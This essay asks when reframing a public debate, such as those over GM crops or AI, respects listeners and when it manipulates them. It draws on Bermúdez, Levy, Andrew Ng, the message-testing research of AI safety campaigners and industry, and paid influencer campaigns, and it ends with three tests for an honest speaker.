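Some people object that reframing is condescending, because a speaker who chooses a topic for its effect has stopped considering that her listeners might be right. Alexander thinks this attitude is common among people who worry about misinformation. He imagines a classroom where everyone believes they are the teacher. They fight over the blackboard and give lectures nobody listens to, and when the test results are terrible, one of them decides the class needs a more engaging curriculum.

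In research on AI messages, for example, Trippenbach and colleagues write that much of the population "may be constitutionally incapable of engaging with" the message of existential risk. The psychological barriers they propose, such as a reluctance to think about death, don't account for people who understood the argument and found it weak.

Moral reframing can seem condescending too, especially if the speaker doesn't share the value she appeals to. But a scientist can honestly tell a parent who worries about purity that insect-resistant corn can need less spraying. The reason is true, and the parent can decide how much it matters. The scientist would be dishonest if she pretended that purity had persuaded her.

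The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez goes further and argues that responding to a frame can be rational. Most decision theorists disagree, holding that how much we want something should not depend on how somebody describes it. Minced beef labelled "75% lean" is the same as beef labelled "25% fat", so a shopper who prefers the first has made a mistake. When people see both descriptions together, they tend to correct themselves.

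Bermúdez accepts this for simple cases but not for difficult choices with several sides to them. One of his examples is Agamemnon, who in Aeschylus's play must sacrifice his daughter to the goddess Artemis before his fleet can sail to Troy. Agamemnon would rather obey Artemis than fail his fleet, and would rather fail his fleet than murder his daughter. If *o* is the sacrifice and *A* is failing the fleet, he prefers

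*F*₁(*o*) to *A*, and *A* to *F*₂(*o*),

where *F*₁ describes the sacrifice as obedience and *F*₂ describes it as murder.

Agamemnon knows that the obedience and the murder are the same act, so pointing this out won't settle his mind as it does the shopper's. Bermúdez thinks it can be rational to be torn between the two descriptions, because each brings out a real reason that the other obscures. A decision theorist could reply that Agamemnon should weigh obedience and murder together as two features of one act. The preferences Bermúdez attributes to him also don't determine what he should do. But on either view, he would be wrong to ignore one of the descriptions.

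Bermúdez applies the same idea to GM food, which some people see as the latest step in thousands of years of selective breeding and others as predatory behaviour by large corporations. He suggests that people in a deadlock step back from their own frame, imagine seeing the issue through the other side's, keep both in mind and compare the reasons each provides.

This is a good defence of adding a frame, but bypassing draws attention away from an existing one. A parent who hears about hunger and stops thinking about allergies still sees only part of the issue. A scientist following Bermúdez's advice would tell the parent, "You're asking whether the corn is safe to eat. I also want to ask what farmers would lose without it, and both questions deserve an answer."

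In *Framing provides reasons*, the philosopher Neil Levy (2022) gives a different reason for thinking that people can respond rationally to frames. He argues that a frame can act as implicit testimony. For example, if a food scientist is asked about allergies and chooses to talk about hunger, a sensible listener may infer that she isn't worried about allergies. Because it is reasonable to rely on an expert's hints, the expert is responsible for what she hints. If she privately doubted the allergy tests and chose to talk about hunger because the topic did well in a survey, she would mislead her audience without saying anything false.

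### When "is it safe?" is the wrong question

Sometimes both sides would do better with a new question. The answer to "Is it safe?" depends on what we compare the technology with, who bears the risk and how much risk is acceptable, even though the question sounds factual. A seed company and its critics could exchange test results for years when their disagreement is about who should control the food supply.

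Alexander later wrote in Slate Star Codex's *Varieties Of Argumentative Experience* (2018) that people sometimes refute points that should never have been made, and that doing so doesn't help. He added that it can be unclear how an argument connects to anything one could prove or refute. His rule that debaters should stick to the subject allows them to agree on a better one.

AI may be a case of this. *UK Compass*, a study of British opinion, concludes that treating AI as a standalone technology issue misses how people experience it. Trippenbach and colleagues similarly conclude from surveys in five countries that most people see AI as one of a set of changes making life more pressured and less stable. They found that people worried about respect and being replaceable as well as losing their pay. A person with these worries learns little from an argument over whether a chatbot is safe.

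### Each side's complaint about the other

Anyone who plans to reframe an "emotional but mistaken" claim probably has opponents who describe her own claims the same way. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and prominent promoter of AI, complains about campaigners who want to slow it down. He says he respects people who sincerely fear human extinction, though he deeply disagrees with them, but he objects to organisations that survey the public to find whatever messages will turn people against AI.

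Ng describes a large study by a British group. It found, according to Ng, that warnings about extinction had largely failed, that AI-enabled warfare and environmental damage worked better, and that job losses and harm to children moved people to act. He accepts that all these subjects deserve serious attention, but he objects that campaigners choose between them by their effect on the public and then present only one side.

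Ng doesn't name the group. It may not be Trippenbach and colleagues, whose survey had no messages about the environment, but they have explained why they did similar research. They believe that AI could cause a catastrophe and that politicians act on issues voters care about. Voters rank AI low, so the researchers expect technology companies to get their way without public pressure. They hope that anger about present harms, such as suicides linked to chatbots, will lead to safety testing before release, independent audits and legal liability, and that these rules will also reduce the risk of catastrophe. They admit that the anger might lead only to something superficial, such as age restrictions.

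These are respectable reasons, and it is not dishonest to start with a real problem that people already care about. But Ng's complaint applies to one of their recommendations. Trippenbach and colleagues explain that people judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples, so news of one teenager's suicide makes them think such deaths are more common than they may be. They then recommend vivid stories of present harms "regardless of how common they may be". A campaigner who follows this advice can expect her audience to overestimate the danger. She could avoid this by saying how often the harm happens, or by admitting that nobody knows.

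Ng's history of nuclear power is one-sided too. He says oil companies spent years creating fear of nuclear energy, which held back its development and led to millions of premature deaths from air pollution. He gives no evidence for the oil companies' role and doesn't mention the cost of reactors, one of the main objections Gamson and Modigliani found.

The writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt had made a similar complaint before Ng. According to Ben's Bites, a newsletter about AI, she objected to safety groups testing which words worked best with which voters. The groups had found that "dangerous AI" worked better with Republicans and "superintelligent AI" with Democrats.

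AI's supporters test messages as well. *Persuasion with Precision* (2026), from the consultancy Teneo, reports tests of arguments for AI on the British public and members of parliament. Only one argument measurably changed public opinion, raising support for AI from what Teneo calls a "referendum-losing" 45% to a "referendum-winning" 56%. Searching for whatever turns people in favour of AI seems no more defensible than searching for whatever turns them against it.

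Critics also accuse the industry of manipulating people by presenting AI as inevitable. Kendall-Taylor thinks such talk makes regulation seem hopeless. He points to an essay in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, compares AI to magic and promises massive prosperity. Kendall-Taylor makes the same complaint about warnings of an unavoidable apocalypse. He prefers to say that AI is a product lawmakers can regulate. He too chose his message partly for its effect, because he wants more demand for regulation, but the message is also true.

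Other critics think the industry's warnings are as self-serving as its promises. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* argues that company heads saw the power of talk about existential risk and used it. Ng partly agrees. He says big AI companies call AI dangerous to block the free distribution of open-source competitors. But the warnings could also have an innocent explanation. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that the companies work with new models weeks before anyone else sees them, so they may be warning about progress the public hasn't seen.

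A company head who profits from a warning may also believe it, and the warning may be true whether or not they do. The digital rights group Fight for the Future has long campaigned against AI in surveillance and warfare. Its director, Evan Greer, says in the group's *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026) that we can't trust what self-interested billionaires say, but should believe that their technology is dangerous. A suspicious motive is a good reason to check a claim, but it doesn't show that the claim is false.

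### Bad arguments from one's own side

Deciding what to do about a mistaken claim can be harder when it helps your own side. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum describes this problem. Its author worries that AI will help people create pandemics or run totalitarian states, and quit a job to work on one of these dangers. Many other people who want to slow AI down give reasons the author finds unconvincing, such as AI's water use. Correcting them means arguing with allies, and successful political movements usually have to accept people with very different values. But the author also thinks that exaggerated objections have done harm by holding back housing, nuclear power and GM crops. The author has decided to keep objecting to arguments that seem wrong, while trying to be less adversarial.

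Kumar, Themelis and colleagues, of a philosophy and psychology lab at Boston University, are less torn. Their views of AI range from cautious optimism to extreme worry. They think many writers, artists and academics feel threatened by AI and have become too willing to accept weak arguments against it, much as company heads believe their own hype. They understand why somebody who fears a catastrophe might use every available criticism of AI in the hope that one works, but they call this counterproductive.

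They offer no experiment to support this, but there are good reasons to agree. Chong and Druckman found that a weak argument sometimes pushed people towards the other side. An opponent who refutes the bottle claim can also make people doubt the better arguments that came with it. And a movement that wins with the wrong argument may get the wrong policy. A town that worries only about water, for instance, may insist on dry cooling and end up with a data centre that needs more electricity on the hottest days.

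Even careful people can easily change the question, as Kumar and colleagues do. They say it is false that AI's data centres use vast amounts of electricity and water, and support this first with figures for a single query. But a query can use very little even though American data centres as a whole used an estimated 192 terawatt-hours in 2024. They then compare AI with other industries, but AI could use less than steel or cement and still use a vast amount. They also say all sides agree that a query takes about 10 to 25 ml of water, but EcoLogits puts a whole email at about 6 ml, so there is less agreement than they suggest. This second mistake hardly helps their argument, since it makes AI look worse.

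### Three tests for a speaker

A speaker who wants to change the question can ask herself whether she would tell the audience why. The scientist could comfortably say, "I'd like to talk about hunger, because tests have found no allergic reactions and I think hunger matters more." She would be less comfortable saying, "I'm talking about hunger because a survey showed that it takes your mind off allergies." People correct themselves about the beef once they see both labels. If a frame would likewise stop working once the audience understood it, the speaker is probably exploiting a mistake.

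Some paid campaigns fail this test. *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* ("Who Is Making Us Anxious About AI", 2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu, describes an offer to the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder. A lobbying firm that would not name its client wanted her to tell her viewers that AI would destroy humanity. It had already decided which papers she should cite and how frightened she should look. She refused. She says people also pay for optimistic messages, and most such deals stay secret. Huxiu reports that Build American AI, a group that opposes regulation, paid creators $5,000 for each optimistic post.

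A campaign can be open about its aims and still give people too little information to judge its claims. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that superintelligent AI could kill everyone, launched an advertising campaign in November 2026 that says so plainly. rcc (2026), in *rcc's Shortform*, complains that the campaign's video appeals to people's feelings about extinction without explaining why superintelligence would cause it. Viewers already agree that extinction would be bad, so they need the missing explanation.

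The speaker should also be ready to answer the original claim if someone asks. This is the main difference between bypassing a claim and dodging it. If a critic of GM corn loses the argument that it causes allergies, she is entitled to start talking about the power of seed companies instead. But if a parent asks whether she still believes the allergy claim, she should say that the evidence is against it. Otherwise she keeps the benefit of a claim she can no longer defend. Viewers can't question an advertisement, so a campaigner who uses one should put the answer where they can easily find it.

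Finally, she should check that the new question lets her opponents raise what they care about. The earlier reply about siting rules doesn't quite do this. It tells residents they have to decide how much water the data centre may take on the hottest day, which assumes the town will let the company build it. Someone who wants no data centre at all would be right to feel cheated. The speaker could instead ask whether there are any conditions on which the town would accept the building, and what should happen if the company can't meet them. Residents can then argue for a water limit, a different site or refusing permission.
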